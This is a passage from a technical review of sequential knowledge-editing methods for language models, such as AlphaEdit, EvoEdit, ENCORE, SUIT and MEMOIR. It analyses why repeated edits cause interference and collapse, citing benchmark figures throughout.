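| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 5,000 | 85.3 | 0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |

In Llama-3 and Qwen3, the covariance protects the model for longer than the projector does. Much of AlphaEdit's early lead over MEMIT probably came from its memory of past edits, because MEMIT with such a memory outlasts AlphaEdit in these two models.

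The order is reversed on GPT-J. SimIE, which also accounts for past edits but has no projector, had an efficacy of zero there after 5,000 edits, so the projector may help in this model. One possible reason is that keys in a model without gates tend to share a common component, and removing a few strong directions could eliminate most of it. But SimIE differs from AlphaEdit in other ways, and nobody has run AlphaEdit without its projector on GPT-J for this many edits.

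Even with BetaEdit, locality in Llama-3 fell from 21.8 to 10.2 per cent after 10,000 edits under the strict scoring. The MMLU score held up better, at 59.0 per cent after 5,000 edits and 57.4 per cent after 10,000, whereas collapsed models scored 10 per cent.

It is hard to tell which part of the repair matters most. After 5,000 edits to Llama-3, efficacy was zero without the penalty on leakage, and also zero with the penalty but without the recomputed projector. The second variant is essentially MEMIT with a memory, plus ρ and a fixed projector, but MEMIT with a memory reached 87.1 per cent. Either the fixed projector reduces efficacy, or BetaEdit gives the stored keys too little weight to protect the model without the recomputed projector. The choice of λ clearly matters, since values of 0 and 10 led to a collapse by 5,000 edits, and 10,000 restricted the edits so much that efficacy fell.

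The recomputed projector may also be stricter than AlphaEdit's. As written, the formula applies the threshold to a matrix in which stored keys are already weighted by λ. With λ = 500, a direction would count as unused only if its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^T$ were below 0.00004. BetaEdit would then combine a stricter projection with the covariance penalty, and its results would not show the effect of either alone.

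### Protecting weights instead of directions

FisherEdit gives up the projector and penalises changes to individual weights. The penalty for the weight in row i and column j is proportional to its diagonal Fisher information $F_{ij}$, the average squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to that weight. Yang and colleagues estimate it from 1,000 MMLU questions. Changing a weight to which the loss is sensitive then costs more than changing one that hardly affects it. Each row of the update still has a closed-form solution:

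$$\Delta_i = R_i\,K_1^T\,(K_1K_1^T + K_pK_p^T + \rho D_i)^{-1}$$

where $D_i$ is a diagonal matrix containing the i-th row of F.

Yang and colleagues contrast this with methods that act on keys, but the Fisher information contains information about keys as well. For a single token, the gradient with respect to $W_{ij}$ is the gradient with respect to the i-th output, $g_i$, times the j-th entry of the key. Its average square is therefore

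$$F_{ij} = \text{mean of } g_i^2\,k_j^2$$

If the two factors were independent, each row of F would be proportional to the diagonal of C. FisherEdit thus restores part of the key covariance, without the correlations between entries, and also accounts for how much each output matters to the model's predictions.

FisherEdit's gains over AlphaEdit are modest. At the same ρ, its locality in Llama-3 is less than a point higher. Across three random orders of the edits, with AlphaEdit at its default setting, locality was nearly the same (73.9 against 73.8 per cent), but FisherEdit had higher generality (92.7 against 90.2). Its clearest practical advantage is that preparation took 18 minutes, compared with almost 11 hours for AlphaEdit's covariance and projector.

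### A null space that shrinks

AlphaEdit computes P once. Past edits receive only a penalty, so later edits can still disturb them. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, give edited keys the same hard protection as the strong directions of stored keys. After each batch they take $PK_1$, the part of the new keys that lies in the space still open to edits, and find an orthonormal basis Q for its main directions. Then they remove these from the projector:

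$$P_{new} = P - QQ^T$$

Lyu and colleagues motivate EvoEdit by measuring "null-space drift", the norm of $PK_p$, which grows over AlphaEdit's series of edits. Despite the name, AlphaEdit's projector $P$ stays fixed. The norm grows because $K_p$ gains a column with every edit, and it would grow as √n over n edits even if all the keys were equally long after projection. The measurement does show that $P$ doesn't protect the keys of edited facts from later edits, and the results confirm this. Lyu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B one at a time, then retested the first 100. With AlphaEdit, accuracy had dropped by 53 per cent on the original prompts and 34 per cent on paraphrases. With EvoEdit, it had dropped by 2 and 7 per cent.

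After 10,000 edits in batches of 100, EvoEdit's efficacy in the same model was 98.3 per cent, compared with 66.8 for AlphaEdit, and its locality was 63.9 per cent, compared with 51.8. Lyu and colleagues prove that, without truncation, P removes exactly the span of all stored and edited keys. But if the stored keys have full rank, that span is the whole space and P is zero from the start. EvoEdit therefore begins with a threshold of 0.01, like AlphaEdit's, so its protection of the model's original knowledge is as approximate as AlphaEdit's.

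Suresh and Hariharan's longer tests agree with the AlphaEdit figure. In Llama-3-8B they measured an efficacy of 69.4 per cent after 10,000 edits, and the MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 out of 1. GPT-J still had an efficacy of 97.8 per cent. Their results after 5,000 edits are harder to accept, because all four models scored between 48 and 49 per cent, which is chance level on this test. GPT-J could reach 97.8 per cent over all 10,000 facts only if at least 95 per cent of the first 5,000 edits were working at the end, and it is not obvious how later edits to other subjects could restore so many lost facts. In BetaEdit's comparison, AlphaEdit also scored 95.9 per cent in GPT-J after 5,000 edits, under stricter scoring. An error in the 5,000-edit measurements seems more likely than a collapse followed by a recovery, although Suresh and Hariharan leave the question open.

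Hard protection also reduces the number of directions available for later edits. If the edited keys are linearly independent and the threshold discards none of them, each edit removes one direction from P. In Llama-3-8B, 10,000 edits would leave about 4,300 of 14,336 directions. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 directions, so none would be left after 6,400 edits. Keys that lie close together use fewer directions, but protecting the first key removes most of the component that an edit to the second key needs.

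Near-identical keys are difficult to edit even with softer protection. Liu and colleagues tried making edits at the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", instead of at the last token of the subject. This reduced efficacy in Llama-3 after 300 edits from 96.8 to 54.7 per cent, and after 2,000 edits efficacy was zero.

With EvoEdit, the same difficulty would arise whenever a fact changes twice. Once EvoEdit has removed the key of "Danielle Darrieux" from the space that $P$ projects onto, $Pk_e$ is close to zero, and so is any later update computed for that key. Protecting the first edit therefore also prevents its correction. The usual tests would not reveal this, because nearly every fact in CounterFact has a different subject.

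## Other causes of damage after editing

An edit shifts the value of another key by the interference coefficient p times δ, so halving δ reduces the shift as much as halving p. AlphaEdit and its successors try to reduce p. Hu and colleagues call overlap, which determines only p, the fundamental reason repeated editing fails. Other researchers attribute the damage to the size of δ, to growing weights or to the model's attention.

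### Targets that are too strong

The search for a new value usually continues long after the new answer has become the most likely one. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (2025, later retitled *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*), Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues found that the unedited Llama-3-8B recalled CounterFact facts with an average probability of 0.49. After an edit with EMMET, the batch version of ROME, it gave the new answers an average probability of 0.99.

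Their remedy is to stop the search as soon as the new answer is the most probable next token in every context the search uses. The table shows the effect on Llama-3-8B. The probabilities come from 1,000 single edits, and the scores (in per cent) from 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100.

| Editor | Search | Probability of new answers | Efficacy | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMET | full | 0.99 | 85.0 | 49.1 |
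| EMMET | stopped early | 0.61 | 93.0 | 55.7 |
| MEMIT | full | 0.77 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| MEMIT | stopped early | 0.41 | 65.8 | 50.3 |
| AlphaEdit | full | 0.75 | 72.7 | 52.9 |
| AlphaEdit | stopped early | 0.33 | 88.4 | 56.5 |

Early stopping changes only the targets. In the lowest edited layer, the keys, C and every interference coefficient stay the same. The gains must therefore come from δ, so overlap alone does not determine how much damage a series of edits does.

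But weaker targets only delay the decline. MEMIT's locality in Llama-3 stayed near 50 per cent, which is chance level. Stopping early can also leave a target too weak. In GPT-2 XL, MEMIT's new answers had an average probability of 0.14, and efficacy after 10,000 edits fell from 94.0 to 91.4 per cent.

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) varied the size of the change more directly, in models trained on synthetic facts. It used ROME to insert false answers at a distance of 1 to 4 from the true one. Accuracy on facts outside the edit fell by about 2 percentage points at distance 1, 67 at distance 2 and 75 at distances 3 and 4. Varying the distance changes the answer but not the subject, so it should change δ but not p. Other factors matter too, because edits that corrected the model's own mistakes lowered this accuracy by about 23 points.

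The direction of δ also matters. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) derives the expected inner product of two updates for editors that compute their updates from gradients. Part of this product comes from the average gradient, which edits have in common, and makes even unrelated edits interfere. Subtracting the average gradient removes this part. In ROME's terms, a component shared by all the δ's can make interference grow linearly instead of with the square root. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) reports this kind of build-up in models that process both images and text, where later edits kept changing the same small set of weights, mostly in the same direction.

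### Growing weights

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues also blame the damage on the growth of the edited matrices. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, MEMIT had increased the matrices' norms more than tenfold, and AlphaEdit had doubled them. On Wikipedia text, the length of the layer 8 MLP's output was 1 per cent of the summed lengths of all module outputs in the unedited model. That share rose to 7 per cent with AlphaEdit and almost 40 per cent with MEMIT. The five layers MEMIT edited together accounted for 85 per cent.

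They call this "importance hacking". The output of the edited layers outweighs that of the rest of the model, which makes the edits succeed but destroys other abilities. The mechanism is plausible because the model rescales the hidden state to a fixed length before each module. If the edited layers add a vector three times as long as the sum of everything else, and at right angles to it, rescaling shrinks everything else to about a third of its former size.

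However, larger weights do not automatically mean larger outputs. For a weight change Δ, the squared norm and the mean squared change in output on ordinary text are

$$\|\Delta\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Delta\Delta^T), \qquad \text{mean of } |\Delta k|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Delta\, C\, \Delta^T)$$

A change along a direction in which keys have a mean square of 0.001 adds as much to the norm as the same change along a direction with a mean square of 1, but it moves the outputs only 1/32 as far. The outputs on Wikipedia text can grow as they did under MEMIT only if the edits overlap with the keys of ordinary words, so that growth is accumulated interference measured on ordinary text instead of on facts, not a separate cause of damage.

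To limit the growth, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the weight change to MEMIT's formula:

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^T(\lambda C + K_1K_1^T + \rho I)^{-1}$$

Yang and colleagues attribute most of AlphaEdit's robustness to penalties like ρI. Combining this penalty with early stopping gives an editor called ENCORE. The table shows the two parts separately, again for 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. Entropy measures how varied the model's text is, and a low value means the text is repetitive.

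| Editor | Efficacy | Locality | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 51.3 | 373 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8 | 50.3 | 561 |
| MEMIT with norm penalty | 85.7 | 58.5 | 367 |
| ENCORE (both) | 88.8 | 60.1 | 524 |

In this model, the penalty saves most of the edits but leaves the text as repetitive as before, while early stopping mainly restores the variety of the text. In Llama-2-7B, the penalty alone and early stopping alone restored variety about equally well.

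The penalty also changes p, because it changes the matrix in the middle of the formula. But it can't reduce the total interference with the stored keys relative to the intended change, since the formula based on $C^{-1}$ already achieves the minimum. In the earlier example with three keys in a plane, a penalty of ρ = 1 (with λ = 1) changes the coefficients for an edit to $k_1$ from 0.366 and −0.293 to 0.455 and −0.182. The sum of their squares rises from 0.22 to 0.24. Less overlap with the corpus keys therefore cannot explain ENCORE's advantage over MEMIT, although interference with particular keys, such as those of other names, could still fall. More likely, the penalty keeps each weight change small, so the next search starts from a less damaged model.

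ENCORE preserved Llama-3's average score on six general language tests through all 10,000 edits, but the edited model's locality was 60.1 per cent, compared with the 89.5 per cent that Fang and colleagues measured for the unedited model. Controlling the targets and the norms seems to protect general abilities better than it protects facts about similar subjects, which are the facts most exposed to overlap.

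Evidence from other editors is mostly correlational. In their work on batch-equivalent editing, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on SST-2, a test of classifying sentences as positive or negative, tended to fall as the edited weights moved away from their initial values. But interference would also tend to grow with the weights.

Two other studies examine which directions the edits disturb. According to *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), the general abilities of Llama-3-8B depend strongly on the dominant singular directions of its MLP matrices, along which a matrix amplifies its input most, and repeated edits gradually corrupt these directions. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) instead locates the weakness in directions along which hidden states hardly vary, where even a small shift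 can be large relative to the normal variation. For example, a shift of 0.05 is five times a normal variation of 0.01. These directions also drift quickly during a series of edits.

The two accounts could both be right, because one concerns weights and the other concerns hidden states. Neither competes directly with overlap as an explanation, since accumulated interference could distort both the weights and the hidden states.

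### Too much attention to the edited subject

Even when two subjects' keys do not overlap, editing a fact about one can damage an answer about the other if the prompt mentions the edited subject. The edit adds δ at the edited subject's name, and attention can carry the effect to the end of the prompt.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* with 1,683 facts, each edited separately. The table gives scores for GPT-J in per cent and uses an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York as the example. The last column gives the scores when the search for the new value includes a penalty for attention heads focusing too strongly on the edited subject.

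| Prompt | Unedited | ROME | ROME with attention penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Louvre Museum is located in" | 82.4 | 80.3 | 80.9 |
| "The color of Eiffel Tower is" | 79.7 | 11.9 | 27.8 |
| "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in" | 62.0 | 30.4 | 49.4 |

The score on the usual locality test (first row) hardly changes after the edit. In the second row, the edited model often prefers "New York" as the colour of the tower. Overlap between subjects can't be the cause here, because the prompt contains the edited subject itself. In the last row, the false statement already causes errors in the unedited model, and the edit lowers the score by another 32 points.

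Wang and colleagues traced the failure to attention by running the edited model with the unedited model's attention weights. Using the unedited weights in ten consecutive layers reduced the probability of the inserted answer by 54 per cent on one of the two failing tests and by 90 per cent on the other. The attention penalty changes only the search for δ, so, like early stopping, it leaves p unchanged. It more than doubled the score in the second row. Efficacy stayed above 99 per cent, and generality fell from 99.6 to 96.4 per cent.

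Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, argue that this excess attention is how ROME and MEMIT work. They trained a single mask that sets a small share of the edited matrix's weights to zero, to make the model prefer the original answers again. For ROME, they trained it on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others. For MEMIT, they used 1,000 edits for training and 1,000 for testing.

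| Method | Model | Weights removed, per cent | Training edits reversed, per cent | Test edits reversed, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 83 | 82 |
| ROME | Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0 | 90 | 79 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 87 | 68 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 82 | 74 |
| MEMIT | Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8 | 87 | 78 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 88 | 70 |

According to the paper's summary, masking reversed over 70 per cent of test edits, but this does not hold for ROME on Qwen. The ROME mask reversed 77 per cent of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59 per cent in Llama on kinds of facts absent from its training data. The mask also removed the extra attention in later layers. When Holmov and colleagues kept it active during new ROME edits, the success rate of those edits fell from 98 to 38 per cent.

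These results are good evidence that the original facts survive an edit. They are weaker evidence that all edits rely on the same weights, because the mask deletes original weights along with the changes. In GPT-2 XL, the changes at the masked positions have a norm of 1.85, compared with 18.47 for the changes across the whole matrix. The changes at a random tenth of the positions would have a norm of about 5.8, so the mask mostly removes weights that the edit changed relatively little. The mask may interrupt a route that any strong signal from this layer needs. A control with a random mask of the same size would help test this for new edits, but Holmov and colleagues do not report one.

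*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) recovers original answers without changing the weights. Its method, MEMENTO, puts extra text before the prompt, which changes the subject's key. The MEMIT edit then has less effect, and the original answer regains support in later layers. This fits the key-value account, in which a smaller coefficient between the edited key and the new one delivers less of δ, leaving less for attention to pick up.

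Some single ROME edits make a model collapse, and the mask largely repaired the cases that Holmov and colleagues list. In the worst case, the mask lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, from about 21.8 million to 55. But the mask also weakens the strong signal from the edited layer, so these repairs do not show that attention caused the collapse.

Excess attention explains failures on prompts that mention an edited subject, and such prompts will be more common when a model has 10,000 edited subjects. But neither Wang and colleagues nor Holmov and colleagues tested a long series of edits, so it is still unknown whether excess attention contributes to the breakdown that such a series can cause.

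### How to tell the causes apart

Each cause should affect different prompts and respond to a different intervention. The tests in the table are proposals, although Wang and colleagues have already run the last one for single edits.

| Cause | Where damage should appear | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Facts with high coefficients from the edited keys | Compare many unedited facts after the same edit |
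| Strong targets | The same facts, but more severely | Multiply the finished weight change by 0.5 or 2 |
| Long outputs from edited layers | All kinds of text | Shrink these outputs to their original length and keep their direction |
| Excess attention | Prompts that mention an edited subject | Restore the unedited model's attention weights |

Overlap is relatively easy to test for, because a single edit adds the same δ everywhere and only the coefficient p varies between facts. If overlap drives the damage, facts with larger p should change more. Baser and colleagues ran a similar test with CLARE, but they compared hidden states instead of whitened keys.

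Scaling the weight change instead varies δ and leaves every p in that layer unchanged. One could also replace δ with a random vector of the same length. If this damaged unrelated facts much less, the direction of δ would matter as well as its length. In a long series of edits, each replacement would have to leave the later edits unchanged. Otherwise, the next searches would produce different targets, and the causes would again be hard to separate.

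### Whether overlap has been shown to cause collapse

Hu and colleagues measured overlap in unedited models and, separately, forgetting under repeated ROME edits, but they report no coefficients for the forgotten facts. They link high coefficients to damage for individual pairs, writing that an edit to Mayakovsky's native language would also change the answer for Bukovsky, but they give no measurements from such an edit. They do not appear to have published a reply to the rival explanations.

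In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring a link between key overlap and damage to earlier edits. They used MEMIT to make two edits to GPT-J and compared the cosine similarity of the two keys with the success of the first edit. When both facts concerned the same subject, the cosine was close to 1 and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. In longer series of edits with ROME, MEMIT and PMET, the first edit was also damaged more when the last one had the same subject.

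Duan and colleagues also edited GPT-J with one, two or three facts per subject while keeping the total number of edits the same. More facts per subject lowered efficacy and generality but left locality and perplexity unchanged. This is direct evidence that strong overlap makes edits overwrite each other, but not that it makes a model collapse. It doesn't refute Hu and colleagues, because damage to other knowledge depends on how much the edited keys overlap with the keys for that knowledge, which the experiment did not vary.

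*Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) adds evidence from closed-form edits that make a model forget. One of its predictions, fixed before the measurements, was that the order of two edits would matter more when they overlapped more. This held in all three models tested, which had 0.5 to 1.1 billion parameters.

Collapse may need a further explanation. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that ROME, editing a different subject each time, made the model forget earlier edits slowly at first and then very many at once. Small shifts that add up can explain the slow phase, and could explain the sudden one if many answers cross a threshold together. But the study predates the correction of ROME's code, and a single faulty edit could also have caused the sudden forgetting.

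Overlap is necessary for a general collapse. If every coefficient between edited and other keys were zero, the edited layer would produce the same outputs as before on any text that mentions no edited subject, however long δ was. But overlap is not sufficient, because Llama-3 still works after a batch edit of 10,000 facts but breaks down when the edits are made one at a time.

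## Giving facts less overlapping keys

An editor can also try to separate the keys before computing an update, for example by removing what the keys of different names have in common or by building a layer that produces better separated keys. Some methods instead write edits to a separate memory and leave the original weights unchanged.

### Removing what names share

Park and colleagues designed their editor, SUIT, around the directions that the keys of many names have in common. With these directions as the orthonormal columns of a matrix U, SUIT replaces the key of the edited subject with

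$$k' = k_e - UU^Tk_e$$

and puts k′ into AlphaEdit's formula. It also restricts the new value. Instead of searching all directions of the hidden state for δ, it looks for just two, one that favours the new answer and one that favours the old, and swaps the hidden state's components along them. Only 24 per cent of the squared length of an ordinary δ lay in this plane. Yet adding that part alone gave the new answer an average probability of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for the other 76 per cent.

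SUIT changes the interference coefficient rather than the key itself, because the model still produces the full key when it processes the name. Without AlphaEdit's projector, a single SUIT edit would follow AlphaEdit's formula with $I - UU^T$ in place of P. AlphaEdit blocks the directions that ordinary text uses most, and SUIT also blocks those that names use most. The minimum interference, summed over all corpus keys, stays the same. SUIT protects other names better but allows more movement elsewhere.

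Another experiment shows why this can work. Park and colleagues placed pairs of names in pairs of contexts and measured how far each part of the key moved when they swapped the name or the context. The table gives their average distances as approximate cosines, assuming the keys have similar lengths.

| Part of the key | Same name, different context | Different name, same context |
|---|---|---|
| Whole key | 0.90 | 0.26 |
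| Shared part | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Remaining part | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Removing the shared part eliminates most of the overlap between different names and only slightly reduces the overlap between contexts. But these are averages over random pairs. Closely related names, such as "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16", may also be similar in the remaining part, in which case SUIT would not separate them.

The next table gives results, in per cent, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on CounterFact, with edits in batches of 100. Park and colleagues used only facts that the unedited model answered correctly, so locality started at 100 per cent. An answer counts only if the model generates it exactly.

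| Editor | Number of edits | Efficacy | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 97.3 | 88.7 | 31.0 |
| New key only | 1,000 | 96.4 | 77.9 | 74.7 |
| New value only | 1,000 | 99.7 | 83.8 | 44.6 |
| SUIT (both) | 1,000 | 99.7 | 90.3 | 74.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 5,000 | 89.7 | 69.4 | 12.8 |
| SUIT (both) | 5,000 | 95.8 | 58.2 | 19.5 |

The new key accounts for nearly all of the gain in locality, but by itself it lowers generality by 11 points. Part of both effects may come from a weaker edit. Based on the distances above, the squared length of a key falls from about 15 to 10 when SUIT removes the shared part. With the experiments' penalty of ρ = 10, the share of δ that arrives would then fall from 60 to 49 per cent for a single edit in one layer without AlphaEdit's projector.

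Each change alone lowers generality, but together they raise it slightly, which is harder to explain. Park and colleagues conclude only that the changes complement each other. SUIT's advantage also doesn't last. After 5,000 edits, its generality is 11 points below AlphaEdit's, and its locality has dropped to 19.5 per cent.

In GPT-J, SUIT raised locality after 1,000 edits from 49.0 to 67.7 per cent, while generality stayed about the same. Changing how much of the key it removed made little difference. Locality was already 63.7 per cent when the removed directions covered a tenth of the keys' squared length, and 68.5 per cent when they covered nine tenths. Removing the strongest shared direction may produce most of the gain, or the new value may matter more than the key in this model.

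Collecting 10,000 keys in each of five layers and finding the shared directions took about 100 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. Each edit afterwards needs almost no extra computation.

### Editing individual features

Hu and colleagues suggest going further by decomposing the knowledge in a model and editing the parts, and also suggest trying larger models with sparser architectures, but they test neither idea. SUIT divides the key coarsely, into two parts. A finer division could use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If the key for Danielle Darrieux consisted of directions for "actress", "French" and her name, an editor could attach the new value to the last direction alone.

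The decomposition would not by itself remove the interference. In an ordinary weight matrix, features that outnumber the dimensions interfere just as keys do. A sparse autoencoder can separate overlapping features because a nonlinear step sets weak matches to zero. The edited model would therefore have to run the autoencoder whenever it answers a question, and the autoencoder would act as a gate for the edit. The approach also requires a feature specific to the edited subject, which the autoencoder's dictionary may not contain.

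### Building an MLP around known facts

The first part of an MLP determines how much the keys overlap, and the closed-form editors leave it unchanged. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, design this part as well. Their simplest construction computes the key from an input x as

$$k(x) = (Ax)\odot(Gx)$$

where A and G are random matrices and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The second weight matrix is then the simple sum of values times keys. If x and z have length one, the inner product of their keys is, up to scale and a random error,

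$$k(x)^Tk(z) \approx (x^Tz)^2$$

Squaring makes small overlaps much smaller. A cosine of 0.26 between two inputs becomes about 0.07 between their keys, and 0.1 becomes 0.01. Larger overlaps shrink proportionally less, so a paraphrase with a cosine of 0.9 keeps about 0.81. But a paraphrase at 0.5 keeps only 0.25, so edits generalize less well to paraphrases like that.

The random error is typically about $1/\sqrt m$ for keys with m dimensions, which is also the typical interference coefficient for random directions. The construction can therefore bring crowded inputs closer to the limit set by the number of dimensions, but it does not lower that limit. For n facts with random inputs and values of size d, Garcia and colleagues prove that the right answer's score exceeds every competitor's by at least

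$$1 - c\,\sqrt{\frac{n\log n}{m\,d}}$$

with high probability, where c is a constant. They also show that no other kernel of the same rank can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. When m equals d, this has the same form as the capacity threshold for linear memories.

A positive lead is enough to store a fact, but not to use it reliably inside a transformer. Garcia and colleagues placed finished MLPs after a trained attention module that had to pick out one relevant token among irrelevant ones. Because attention passed on slightly noisy inputs, recall became reliable only once the lead was clearly above zero. For the same number of facts, an earlier construction by Nichani and colleagues needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as Garcia and colleagues' best variant, and 15 to 63 times as many within a transformer.

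One way to edit facts is to build a new MLP from the changed list of facts and swap it for the old one. In a proof of concept, this changed the target facts almost perfectly without side effects, whereas the scores of earlier editing methods fell to as low as about 30 per cent when a tenth of the facts changed. The swap avoids accumulated interference because the new MLP is built from a complete list of facts. No such list exists for a trained language model, whose MLPs also do more than store facts.

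The paper also proves an identity that puts a limit on how far anyone should want to reduce overlap. In the notation used here, take any n example keys whose average $k_ik_i^T$ is an invertible matrix C. Then the layer's output for any key k is

$$Wk = \frac1n\sum_i (k_i^TC^{-1}k)\;Wk_i$$

because the sum on the right equals $W\,C\,C^{-1}k$. The weights in the sum are inner products in whitened space, the same quantities that cause interference after an edit. If a new text had no whitened overlap with any example, the layer would return zero for it. This holds for every matrix, so it is no evidence of how training stores facts. But it does show that a layer responds to new text through the same overlap that spreads an edit.

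### Separate memory with sparse masks

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, add a second matrix $W_m$ next to the original one in a single layer and make all edits there. (This is not the Wang of the study on attention.) The matrix starts at zero, and the layer's output becomes

$$Wk + W_m\,(M\odot k)$$

where M is a mask of zeros and ones that lets through only s of the m entries of the key. MEMOIR averages the keys over all tokens of the prompt, subtracts the average for 100 unrelated prompts, and marks the s largest entries. It then shuffles the marked positions in a fixed way, so that edits avoid the entries with the strongest activations. The editor trains only the columns of $W_m$ that the mask leaves open, so this is gradient descent and not a closed-form edit.

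Wang and colleagues intend the masks to give different edits different parameters, but the columns soon run out. If each mask opened a tenth of them, no more than ten edits could have entirely separate columns. Two unrelated masks share about $s^2/m$ columns. If the key entries have similar sizes and random signs, the typical interference coefficient between the two masked keys is

$$\frac{\sqrt{s^2/m}}{s} = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}$$

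which is no smaller than for full keys in random directions. The masks do reduce overlap that comes from a component shared by all keys, by a factor of about s/m. With a tenth of the columns open, an average cosine of 0.11, as in Llama-3.1, would contribute only about 0.011, which matters most in a long series of edits.

MEMOIR protects unrelated facts mainly with a gate. It stores the mask of every edited prompt. For each new prompt, it finds the stored mask that shares the most open positions with the prompt's own mask. If the overlap exceeds a threshold, the layer applies the stored mask and uses the memory. Otherwise, the layer switches the memory off, and its output is exactly that of the original layer.

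The minimum derived for a weight change that acts on every key does not apply to a layer with a gate. Interference then depends on which prompts open the gate, rather than on the matrix. If the gate matched a question about the iPhone 11 to an edited one about the iPhone 16, the layer could apply most of the wrong edit. A lower threshold opens the gate for more paraphrases, but also for more unrelated prompts.

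In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the distribution of mask overlap had distinct peaks for edited prompts, paraphrases and irrelevant prompts on two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues report that MEMOIR handled up to 15,000 single edits with a better balance of efficacy, generality and locality than earlier editors. Closely related subjects are a harder test for the gate than irrelevant prompts. Long prompts could also be a problem, because the mask depends on an average over all tokens, to which a short question would contribute little.

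The memory adds about 59 million weights to Llama-3-8B, less than 1 per cent of the model. Each stored mask takes up 14,336 bits, so the masks for 15,000 edits take up about 27 megabytes. The search for the closest mask takes longer as edits accumulate, unless an index speeds it up.

### Selecting a fact before reading its value

In *TANSAR*, Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) store facts in an external memory, which is the simple sum of keys times values, and get the keys from a sentence encoder. Before storing a key, they subtract the average of all keys, which removes part of what the keys have in common. They deliberately keep related keys correlated, because paraphrases depend on the overlap.

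Their analysis gives the same dimensional limit in terms of crosstalk, the error that other stored items add to an output. With n keys in d dimensions and values at right angles to each other, the mean squared crosstalk is at least n/d − 1. They tested this with 4,096 artificial keys in 1,024 dimensions and random values, for which the formula gives a limit of 3. The measured crosstalk was 4.0 for random keys, 17.3 for correlated keys and 10.2 for correlated keys after subtracting the average. The memory still identified at least 99.5 per cent of the values in each case.

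Deleting an item changes a neighbour's output by the cosine of their keys times the deleted value. With 1,024 correlated keys, deletion changed the outputs of other items by a median of 1.8 per cent, but the closest neighbour's by 16.1 per cent on average. Subtracting the average key lowered the median to 1.2 per cent but did not reduce the change in the closest neighbour's output, which was 18.4 per cent. As with SUIT, removing a shared component does not separate the keys of closely related items.

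To find out which stored item produced an output, Abdulla and colleagues divide the largest contribution by the sum of all contributions. If all keys have a cosine of $\bar\mu$ with each other, this ratio for an exactly stored key among b items is

$$\frac{1}{1+(b-1)\,\bar\mu}$$

With 10,000 items and a cosine of 0.04, even a perfect match accounts for only 1/401 of the total. They therefore compute the ratio over only the best candidates. With 32 candidates, the ratio averaged 0.090 for stored items and 0.035 for new items on the same topics, and it separated the two groups perfectly.

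TANSAR applies the same principle to questions that combine two to four facts. It searches for chains of stored facts, discards any that contain a superseded fact, and reads values only from the best remaining chain. The test used an invented graph with about 3,000 facts, 450 edits, and 1,200 entities in 40 clusters. Entities in the same cluster had a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the memory kept the superseded facts. The table also includes a modern Hopfield memory, which weights stored items by an exponential function of their similarity to the query, so the best matches dominate. A contradiction is an answer that relies on a superseded fact.

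| Method | Correct answers, per cent | Contradictions, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over all stored items | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Sum over the eight best candidates | 44.5 | 21.1 |
| TANSAR | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| TANSAR without the check for superseded facts | 74.9 | 25.1 |
| Hopfield memory, superseded facts kept | 78.2 | 22.2 |
| Hopfield memory, superseded facts deleted | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The first row looks worse than it is because every step of a question has to succeed. If errors at each step were independent, a success rate of about 18 per cent per step would produce that result. Even so, selecting items clearly works much better than adding them all up. Selection alone cannot distinguish an old fact from its replacement, since their keys are almost identical. The memory also needs a record of which facts are out of date, and with one, the simpler Hopfield memory does slightly better than TANSAR.

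TANSAR thus shifts the problem of interference to finding the right facts and keeping the record of edits. With 20,000 stored items, updating the memory took 13.6 milliseconds per edit on an ordinary processor. To handle paraphrases, TANSAR uses a learned map from the model's hidden states to the keys. The map found the right key for nearly all held-out paraphrases, but Abdulla and colleagues generated those hidden states artificially from the keys. In the graph test, the "base model" that answers when TANSAR abstains is also a stand-in, a copy of the graph before the edits. The researchers leave tests in language models such as Llama to future work, so we don't yet know whether the map would work as well on hidden states from a real model.
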